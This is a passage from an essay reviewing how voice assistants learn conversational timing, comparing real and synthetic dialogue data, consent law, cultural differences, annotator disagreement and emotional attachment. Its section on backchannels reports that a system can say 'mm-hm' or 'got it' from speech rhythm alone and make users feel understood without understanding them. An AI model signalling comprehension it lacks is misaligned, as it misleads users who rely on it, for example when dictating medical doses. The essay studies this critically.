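0.4 × φ(1.5) ÷ Φ(−1.5) − 0.6 ≈ 0.18 seconds

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Overlaps in real telephone conversations have a median length of about 0.2 seconds, so the synthetic overlaps are about the right length, even if there are too few of them.

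But the rule ignores what people are saying. An eager "yes" and a reluctant "no" have the same 6.7 percent chance of starting early. They also have the same chance of starting late:

P(gap > 0.7) = 1 − Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.40

In real conversation, a delay of at least 0.7 seconds often precedes an unwelcome answer. In this data, 40 percent of all answers come that late, whether or not they are welcome. A model trained on these gaps can learn their average length, but it cannot learn from the words when to speak, because the gaps don't depend on the words.

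Real gaps don't solve this problem if the software still assigns them at random. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes test dialogues with gaps sampled from the statistics of real conversations. This makes the range of gaps realistic, but an agreement that should come quickly can still get the longer gap that preceded someone's refusal. Barge-ins also had to be created separately because they are so rare in ordinary conversation.

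Randomly placed backchannels are worse. Suppose software inserts Joel's 0.3-second "mm-hm" at a random point in Mara's 4.2-second request. It could start anywhere from 0 to 3.9 seconds. Mara doesn't begin to say "long screws" until 1.9 seconds, so the chance that Joel acknowledges the request before she has said what she wants is:

1.9 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 49 percent

A model trained on many such examples would say "mm-hm" about as often as the speakers in the data did, but without any connection to what it had heard.

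### Overlaps with a reason

Tencent's method places each overlap according to the words. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the conversation as a list of events. For each event it gives the speaker, the words, the purpose and the earlier event that it responds to. A synthesiser then voices each event separately, and another program measures when each word begins and ends. The start time of an event is:

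start = start of the earlier event + position of the chosen word + gap + small adjustment

If Joel's "mm-hm" responds to the word "screws", which ends 2.7 seconds into Mara's request, and the adjustment is 0.1 seconds, it starts at:

0.0 + 2.7 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 2.8 seconds

If the synthesiser speaks more slowly and "screws" ends at 3.0 seconds, the "mm-hm" moves to 3.1. The software also has a record of why each overlap happened, so it can add labels that ordinary recordings lack. It can label "mm-hm" as a reason for the system to keep talking and "wait, it's slipping" as a reason to stop, even if the two sounds are equally long.

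This improves on random placement if DeepSeek-V4-Pro can predict where a listener would respond. GPT-4 Omni was bad at finding those places in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer, but Tencent's researchers didn't compare its choices with those of human listeners. They found that it tended to repeat itself. In one set of 45 conversations, it wrote no barge-ins. When they showed it examples of its earlier conversations and told it not to repeat them, it wrote 46 barge-ins.

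They then trained Moshi on about 5,900 of the English clips. In new conversations, Moshi took 44 percent of the turns it should have taken before this training and 85 percent afterwards. Its timing was still poor, with an F1 score for starting to speak that rose only from 0.07 to 0.15, even when starts up to 0.24 seconds early or late counted as correct.

The new conversations came from the same pipeline as the training clips, so the improvement may partly reflect Moshi learning the habits of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results don't include a test on recorded human conversation or with live users.

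Two smaller collections concentrate on particular events. *InteractSpeech* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides 150 hours of synthetic English dialogue for teaching models to handle interruptions and similar events. The speech was made from 90,000 texts and averages about six seconds per text, so each example can show an interruption but little of the conversation around it. *DuplexDrama* (2026) offers 800 hours in two languages, with longer scenes, expressive voices and background sounds. It criticizes most earlier synthetic collections for consisting of clean read speech or simple exchanges.

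### What listeners preferred

Nvidia's PersonaPlex is probably the best example in favour of synthetic dialogue. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (*PersonaPlex*, 2026) trained it on 1,840 hours of customer-service conversations and 410 hours of questions and answers, all written by language models. For the customer-service calls, they used a synthesiser that generates both voices together, which gives it some control over the timing. For the rest, they joined separate recordings, sometimes overlapping them so that one speaker cut into the other.

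Listeners rated short samples from several systems for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | General conversation | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| Gemini Live | 3.72 | 3.22 |
| Freeze-Omni | 3.51 | 2.38 |
| Moshi | 3.11 | 2.83 |

PersonaPlex leads Gemini in both general conversation and customer service, but only its lead in customer service exceeds the margin of error. Its improvement on Moshi is large in both. But PersonaPlex started as a copy of Moshi, which had already been trained on Fisher, so these results don't test synthetic speech alone.

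More synthetic speech didn't always help. PersonaPlex gave slightly better answers after interruptions when trained on a quarter of the synthetic speech than when trained on all of it, though it was a little worse at keeping to its role in customer service.

Roy and colleagues then added 1,217 hours of real conversation from Fisher to the training data for the version they released to the public, partly to make the model's backchannels more natural.

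| Measure | Synthetic training only | Released version with Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the turn during a recorded pause | 66% | 43% |
| Takes the turn when the user has finished | 99% | 91% |
| Backchannels per minute | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance from human backchannel timing (0 is a perfect match) | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The released version produces backchannels more often and interrupts fewer pauses, but its backchannels are no better timed. The improvements may not be due to Fisher, because the developers also changed the synthetic voices and used a different synthesiser for the customer-service calls. Still, they evidently thought Fisher could supply something their synthetic conversations lacked.

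Pan, Landreth and Singh built a system that adds missing backchannels to existing conversations (*Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling*, November 2026). They designed it for video games, in which actors usually record their lines alone. One model predicts whether a line should get a backchannel and whether it should be neutral, like "uh-huh", or emotional, like "wow". A second model tries various starting times and picks the one that makes the whole exchange most probable. If necessary, it also adds a short pause to the other person's line.

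Both models were trained on Meta's Seamless Interaction recordings, so this method also depends on real conversation. With sound, the first model found 49 percent of the places where a real listener had responded, but without it only 25 percent. The model also uses the lines that come next, which is fine for making training data but impossible in a live conversation.

Twenty people compared the system's output with that of other systems, and preferred its backchannels to PersonaPlex's 67.5 percent of the time. They also compared its timing of whole turns with a simple rule that leaves 0.2 seconds between turns. They preferred the system's timing 64 percent of the time for dramatic scenes with real actors, but were almost evenly split for casual conversation, preferring it 53 percent of the time.

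That last result comes from people overhearing a conversation between two others. They may have accepted fixed gaps because they weren't trying to take a turn, so natural gaps could still matter as much as researchers suppose. The result also doesn't show how a system trained on fixed gaps would treat a user who pauses mid-sentence.

### Rebuilding a real conversation

*Conversational Voice* (He, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) combines separation and synthesis. Its pipeline first separates a recording with DialogueSidon, then voices the same words in clean synthetic copies of the speakers' voices, with timing meant to restore the original pauses and overlaps. A language model then writes a continuation of the conversation, which the pipeline also voices.

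An automatic measure of sound quality rose at each step, from 3.6 out of 5 for the separated recordings to 4.4 for the rebuilt ones and 4.6 for the continuations. The rebuilt versions were also 26 percent longer on average because the synthetic voices took longer to say the same words. When He and colleagues matched events in the rebuilt versions with the originals, the F1 score was 0.86 for backchannels but only 0.66 for overlaps. The continuations had 13 percent fewer backchannels per minute than the rebuilt versions, and 16 percent fewer interruptions.

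Google's Gemini gave the continuations 4.8 out of 5 for natural dialogue. No people rated them, and a language model may not lower its score for the loss of a few interruptions. He et al. acknowledge that they need human listeners. They also warn that quality filters may reject some accents, noisy rooms and people who overlap a lot, which would make the remaining conversations easier to process and less varied.

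### A test with equal hours

Both sides concede a good deal. Tencent's researchers accept that real recordings have natural timing, and Lu et al., who think recordings set the limit on what models can do, recommend better synthesis as one of the quickest ways to get more data. DuplexChat and ConversationalVoice both say they haven't yet shown that their data improves a voice model. He et al. propose training matched models on separated speech alone, on separated and rebuilt speech, and on all three of their data types.

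That comparison would be more informative if it also included the original two-channel recordings. A team could take 800 hours of CANDOR, which DialogueSidon didn't learn from, and make several versions of the same conversations:

| Version | How the team would make it | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Keep the original two tracks | Nothing |
| Separated | Mix the tracks together and separate them with DialogueSidon | Some overlaps and backchannels |
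| Re-voiced | Have synthetic voices say the same words as close to the original times as possible | The sound of the voices |
| Synthetic | Write 800 hours of new conversations on the same topics, placing overlaps by meaning | Voices, words and timing |

The team would train a copy of the same model on each version, then have people talk to the results without knowing which was which. Each person could do a short task with two of the models and choose the better one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60–40 preference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each comparison would need about:

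[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 194 people

The team should also measure each model's timing directly, because users might prefer a model for its pleasant voice.

Comparing models trained on equal hours would be slightly unfair to podcasts, whose main advantage is their quantity, so another model could be trained on all 282,634 hours of DuplexChat's English. If it did better than the model trained on 800 real hours, developers could tolerate a fair number of separation errors. If the re-voiced conversations worked as well as the real ones but the newly written ones did worse, the timing of real talk would matter more than its sound. Developers could then get much of the benefit from a record of who said what and when, without using anyone's voice.

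## Whose conversations to collect, and how closely machines should imitate them

Even a bare record of who said what and when involves two people, one of whom may not have agreed to it. Developers who want natural conversation also have to choose which languages and speakers to include, what kinds of relationship to learn from, and how much of the recorded behavior a machine should copy. Experiments can inform these choices, but people who accept the same evidence may still disagree because they weigh privacy or convenience differently.

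### Two people on the line

Suppose Mara and Joel sort out the shelf by phone, and Mara has signed up for an app that pays her to record her calls. The recording would show when Joel says "mm-hm" and how quickly he asks about the screws, even though he didn't sign up.

In September 2025, Neon launched an app that pays users for recorded calls and sells the recordings to AI companies. Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*, reports that eight days later it was the second most popular free app in Apple's store. TechCrunch reporters then found that any logged-in user could reach other users' recordings, transcripts and phone numbers, including the numbers they had called, according to Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*. Some transcripts seemed to come from covert recordings of in-person conversations. Neon's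 founder shut down the servers, brought in outside security experts and relaunched the app in early November. It climbed to third place, and by March 2026 the company had $25 million.

Schneier and Palmer call paid call recording a niche idea and warn that it would cause massive privacy concerns on a large scale. Neon's quick recovery suggests the practice may not stay niche.

Many American states require both parties to consent before anyone records a call. A privacy lawyer quoted by The American Bazaar thinks Neon records only one side to avoid wiretap laws, and another suspects it may record whole calls and then remove the other person's voice. Either way, a one-sided recording loses most of what makes a call useful for teaching timing. Mara's track would contain two 0.7-second silences, the first while she looks for a word and the second while Joel asks a question, but her track alone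 wouldn't show which is which.

Illinois has a stricter rule for voiceprints, mathematical representations of a person's voice. Before collecting one, a company must give written notice of the purpose and duration and obtain a written release, according to Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), which a law firm filed for plaintiffs suing under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, counts nine such class actions from one week in May 2026, against companies including Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Plaintiffs claim protection even for public recordings, as in the suit described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

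The Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), which discusses a suit over Amazon's Alexa with potentially more than a million class members. With a class that large, one negligent violation per member would cost Amazon over a billion dollars. The first settlement over voiceprints was much smaller. Whole Foods paid $300,000 in a case brought by 330 warehouse workers.

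It isn't clear yet whether training a model on a voice breaks this law. Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Meisel reports that the cases could depend on whether the voiceprints identify anyone. The same question was open in a separate suit against Meta that a federal judge allowed to continue, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. In another case, a judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of personal data when opening an account, as Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports.

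An agreement like that might cover Mara, but it's hard to see how it could cover Joel if he has no account. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a suit by Katelin Cruz, who was in Joel's position. An AI tool had recorded her at a nonprofit group's meeting, and the complaint alleges that the tool's maker collects voices without written consent, even from people who don't know the tool is there.

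Podcasters know they are being recorded and have agreed to have an audience, but that isn't the same as agreeing to train a voice model. DuplexChat draws on more than a million podcast episodes, so asking every speaker for permission would be a huge job. Nakata and colleagues release links and segment lengths instead of the audio, mainly to avoid copyright problems, and they let speakers and rights holders ask for removal. Removal helps only people who find out they are in the collection, and it doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the episode.

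According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on ChatGPT users' text conversations unless they opt out. Its *Voice Dictation FAQ* says it trains on audio only from consumers who have chosen to share their recordings, and that a single setting stops sharing from both dictation and voice chat.

The GPT-Live system card gives more detail about testing than about training. For some safety tests, OpenAI used recordings from users who had chosen to share them. It checked their permissions, excluded anyone who had opted out, and took steps to remove personal information. The card describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data, but it doesn't name the datasets or give their size in hours, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-Live's timing was learned from its users' conversations. Shared recordings can also include people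 in the background, such as housemates, and the user can't consent for them.

Experiments could show how much worse a model performs if developers leave Joel out of the training data or replace his voice with a synthetic one, but they can't determine whether a better assistant would justify recording him without asking.

### Languages and speakers that the recordings leave out

At least 90 percent of the hours in the main public two-channel collections are in English, even counting CallHome's calls in five other languages. DuplexChat adds a great deal of Japanese, but nothing in languages other than English and Japanese.

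A model trained on American calls learns American timing. People in every culture studied so far treat a silence as meaningful once it lasts more than a few hundred milliseconds, but Dingemanse and Liesenfeld note that the threshold varies. With speakers from another culture, the model could therefore mistake an ordinary pause for reluctance, or answer so late that it seems reluctant.

DuplexChat gives a rough idea of how much conversations differ, though its separation software makes more mistakes in Japanese. The English podcasters change turns 6.2 times a minute and the Japanese 10.5 times. The average turn lasts 7.9 seconds in English and 4.0 in Japanese.

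These differences can make the same fault more annoying in one language than in another. Suppose a voice agent wrongly stops talking for one in ten of the user's backchannels, and the user produces half of all the backchannels in a conversation. At the rates in DuplexChat (3.1 a minute in English and 5.6 in Japanese), the agent would stop by mistake this often:

English: 1 ÷ (0.1 × 3.1 ÷ 2) ≈ every 6.5 minutes

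Japanese: 1 ÷ (0.1 × 5.6 ÷ 2) ≈ every 3.6 minutes

A benchmark that reports only the error rate would score the agent equally in both languages.

Developers can correct some differences without a large new corpus. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) describes a component that sets how often a full-duplex model backchannels. One setting matches the human rate in a set of recordings, and others produce fewer or more backchannels. A developer could use a component like this to make an English-trained model backchannel as often as Koreans do. But Dingemanse and Liesenfeld infer that Korean has more places where a backchannel fits, so the extra backchannels might come at the wrong moments.

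Speakers of the same language differ too. Young children hardly backchannel, according to research reviewed in *TANDE* (2026), and the habit grows through adolescence. The same review reports that women treat backchannels as signs of attention, while men interpret them as agreement or an attempt to control the conversation. If so, two users could interpret the same "mm-hm" differently. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) cites work on voice assistants for people with dementia, in which the assistants often replied when users paused briefly mid-sentence, which frustrated them. A collection of calls between fluent adults would give a model few examples of such pauses.

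OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. In a live demonstration, it spoke Hindi with a heavy American accent and bookish phrasing, according to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*. Hindi speakers would notice that at once. It is harder to notice that an assistant backchannels too rarely, and users may just find it cold.

Wider coverage raises the problem of consent again. Many of the recordings in Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's 63 languages come from language documentation projects, and archives made them available for research. A company that wanted to train a commercial model on them should probably ask the speakers again. In a small community, people may also easily recognise who is talking.

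### Friends, strangers and customers

How people talk also depends on their relationship. An assistant could learn something useful from each of these recordings, but also something unhelpful:

| Recording | Worth learning | Better not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends planning a trip | Quick replies, open disagreement | References to things only they know |
| Two strangers paired for a study | Backchannels, pauses, changes of speaker | Small talk with no purpose |
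| A caller and a travel agent | Checking details, handling a change of mind | Long turns by the agent |
| A user and a voice assistant | What people want from an assistant | Habits that users adopt to avoid its faults |

Recordings of users with an assistant match how the model will be used and require consent from only one person, but people change how they talk when a machine is listening. Rudaz and colleagues studied video of visitors with a Pepper robot in a museum in 2022, and of people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at home in 2025 while they played cards or read the newspaper. In both settings, people organised their talk around the risk that anything they said would set off an unwanted reply.

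A user who learns that saying "uh-huh" makes the assistant start a new answer has good reason to stop saying it. A model trained on that user's recordings would then learn that users rarely backchannel. Unlike the older voice mode, GPT-Live doesn't wait for silence, but recordings from before July 2026 still contain any habits the older mode encouraged.

Developers can select parts of a recording. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld measured how evenly two people share the talk in a moving ten-second window, which let them separate lively exchanges ("chat") from stretches in which one person tells and the other listens ("chunks"). An assistant needs to handle both, and to take either role in a chunk. It listens while Mara explains what she wants, and it should expect her to say "mm-hm" while it explains how to fit the bracket. Developers could look for suitable stretches in all four kinds of recording,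 although recordings of friends and strangers would still lack many of the requests that an assistant gets.

A comparison on equal hours could show which mix works best, but only after someone decides what the assistant is for. A language tutor should wait much longer than an agent taking a pizza order. In September 2026, OpenAI gave outside developers more control over how GPT-Live-1 speaks and acts, so one model may now have to fill several roles.

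### When annotators disagree

Some training and most testing depends on labels that people attach to moments in a conversation, such as "the listener should backchannel here". People agree about some of these much more than others. *Instruct-FD* (2026), a benchmark for whether voice models follow instructions about turn-taking, includes a study with human participants:

| What the situation calls for | Average score in the human study |
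|---|---|
| Carry on after the user's "mm-hm", laugh or similar | 98.8% |
| Respond when the user asks for a repeat, a change or a stop | 98.3% |
| Keep listening | 93.2% |
| Interrupt, for example to correct a false statement | 81.2% |
| Backchannel | 63.7% |

There is little dispute about how a system should react to a user's backchannel, but much about when it should produce one. The score was only 50 percent when the instruction was to backchannel at the ends of clauses.

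Researchers usually handle disagreement by picking a cutoff, which can make small differences look large. In the earlier study of transition points, a place needed at least 18 responses from about 59 listeners to count, so one with 17 was left out, while one with 18 counted as much as one with 55.

Keeping the proportions avoids this. Suppose six of ten annotators think Joel should say "mm-hm" after "long screws" and four think he should stay silent. A common measure of error for training is:

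loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here p is the label and q is the probability that the model gives to "mm-hm". A majority vote sets p to 1, while the annotators' actual split sets it to 0.6. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Label | Model gives "mm-hm" 60% | Model gives "mm-hm" 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (p = 1) | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Annotators' split (p = 0.6) | 0.67 | 1.85 |

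Where people are divided, training on the majority vote rewards a model for near certainty, whereas training on the split in their votes gives the lowest loss when the model's predicted probabilities match that split.

Proportions also let a developer account for how bad each kind of mistake is. If a fifth of annotators hear a sound as "wait" and the rest hear it as "mm-hm", a system that follows the majority will keep talking. But if ignoring a real "wait" is four times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the system should stop whenever the chance of a real "wait" is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent, which puts this example exactly at the threshold. Someone still has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, because annotators can't settle that by voting on labels.

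Averaging over everyone would be a mistake, because a backchannel rate halfway between the English and Korean ones would suit neither group. Another objection to labels, from Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, is that fixed categories make the meaning of a turn look more settled than it is. A recording of what happened next is often a better guide to what a turn meant than another annotator.

Developers can also ask people to rate the placement of a backchannel instead of choosing the one right moment for it, so two different placements can both get the top rating. *Controlling Backchannels* tested its component this way on 35 short clips. Each clip had three versions, one with the backchannel where the person had said it, one with it at a random point, and one with it where the model put it. Four annotators rated each version from 1 to 5, for 420 ratings in all.

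### Should a machine say "mm-hm"?

Coping with a user's pauses and backchannels is a separate ability from producing backchannels, though the two tend to get mixed up. A system could wait through Mara's pause without ever saying "mm-hm". Hardly anyone objects to a system that copes well with pauses and backchannels, but evidence that users like fewer interruptions doesn't show that they want a machine to sound like a person listening.

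There are good arguments for producing them anyway. OpenAI says GPT-Live uses phrases like "mhmm" and "got it" so that users know it is following. Without any signal, someone giving long instructions can't tell whether the system is still listening. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) cites an experiment by Bavelas and others in which people told stories better when the listener's responses fitted the story than when they were generic.

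People may also pick up habits from their machines. Schneier and Palmer cite a 2022 study finding that children who used voice commands at home became curt with other people. If so, an assistant that takes part in ordinary conversation might do less harm than one that has to be given commands.

The main objection is that a model can learn to say "mm-hm" at the right moments from the rhythm of Mara's speech alone, whether or not it understands her. When Joel says it, she has some reason to think he has understood. "Got it" is worse, because it means the listener has understood, while "mm-hm" may mean only that he is paying attention.

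*DuplexAct* (2026) offers a way to test for this. One model checks the transcript to confirm that a sound is a backchannel, and a second classifies the audio as expressing understanding or doubt. The test then checks whether the system's later replies are consistent with that signal. If its "mm-hm" expressed understanding, its later replies shouldn't show that it was confused at the time, unless the user has said something new that explains the change. A strict judge might fail Joel, who said "mm-hm" before asking "These ones?". People also signal understanding too early, so the fair standard for a machine may be how often it does this compared with a person.

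Users aren't good at detecting when a system misunderstands them. In *PAIR* (2026), people talked with an agent that estimated their emotions. They rated how well it understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings had little to do with how accurate its estimates were. Participants never saw the estimates, so they were judging the conversation, and many of them valued follow-up questions. A system can therefore make people feel understood without understanding them very well, which helps its developer but not always the user.

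Backchannels may have less influence than either side assumes. *TANDE* reports that young adults' rapport, empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between verbal and nonverbal backchannels from an animated agent. What the agent said may have mattered more. The study covered only young adults in emotional conversations, and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there was no effect.

Machines can also copy how people converse without imitating any particular person. Former NPR host David Greene is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product, and a California judge has let the case go forward (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitating real people.

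### Attachment

The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* argues that an AI that sounds more human will probably make emotional dependence more likely. The largest relevant trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), only partly supports this. In the trial, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. At first, the voice versions seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence. That advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. If a more expressive voice were the danger, one would expect the advantage to shrink more with the engaging voice.

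People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But the researchers randomized the version, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same trial, which OpenAI and MIT ran together. The trial took place before GPT-Live, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot says "mhmm" while its user talks.

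Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), examined how attachment might develop. It tested whether people who want company see a chatbot as more human, and whether seeing it that way increases its effect on their relationships with other people. If so, human-like listening would most affect the people who most want company.

OpenAI's own figures on emotional reliance point in two directions. Scores are out of 1, and higher is safer:

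| Test prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users' recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Written by OpenAI and voiced synthetically | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

OpenAI calls the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant. If the drop is real, failures rose by half, from 12 in 100 to 18. OpenAI also built the test around cases that the older models handled badly, which should have made the newer model look better by comparison. But the card doesn't give the number of prompts, and a test would need about 550 for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size. The result is therefore mainly a reason to run a larger test.

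The improvement on synthetic prompts is larger, but OpenAI cautions that success on clear, constructed cases may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous. Both tests score the model's replies, so neither measures whether people become attached over months of conversation, but OpenAI says it will monitor emotional reliance over the longer term.

### What an experiment could settle

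A trial could test whether "mm-hm" gives false reassurance. People would give a voice assistant instructions for a short task, and in each session the researchers would make it misunderstand one detail. The assistant would backchannel with half the participants and otherwise behave the same with everyone. The main result would be how many people caught the mistake before it mattered. If 60 percent caught it without backchannels and 50 percent with them, the trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 780 people in total, fewer than took part in the trial of voice and text.

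Researchers could run the same design for months, measuring loneliness and dependence, to test whether backchannels increase attachment. They would have to vary the backchannels while keeping the voice and answer quality the same. No comparison of GPT-Live with its predecessor has done this.

Suppose the trial found that backchannels made conversations smoother but left more misunderstandings uncorrected. Someone listening to a bedtime story would probably accept that, but someone dictating a dose of medicine shouldn't. A developer could reasonably turn backchannels on for stories and off for dictating doses, or have the assistant repeat the dose instead of saying "got it".
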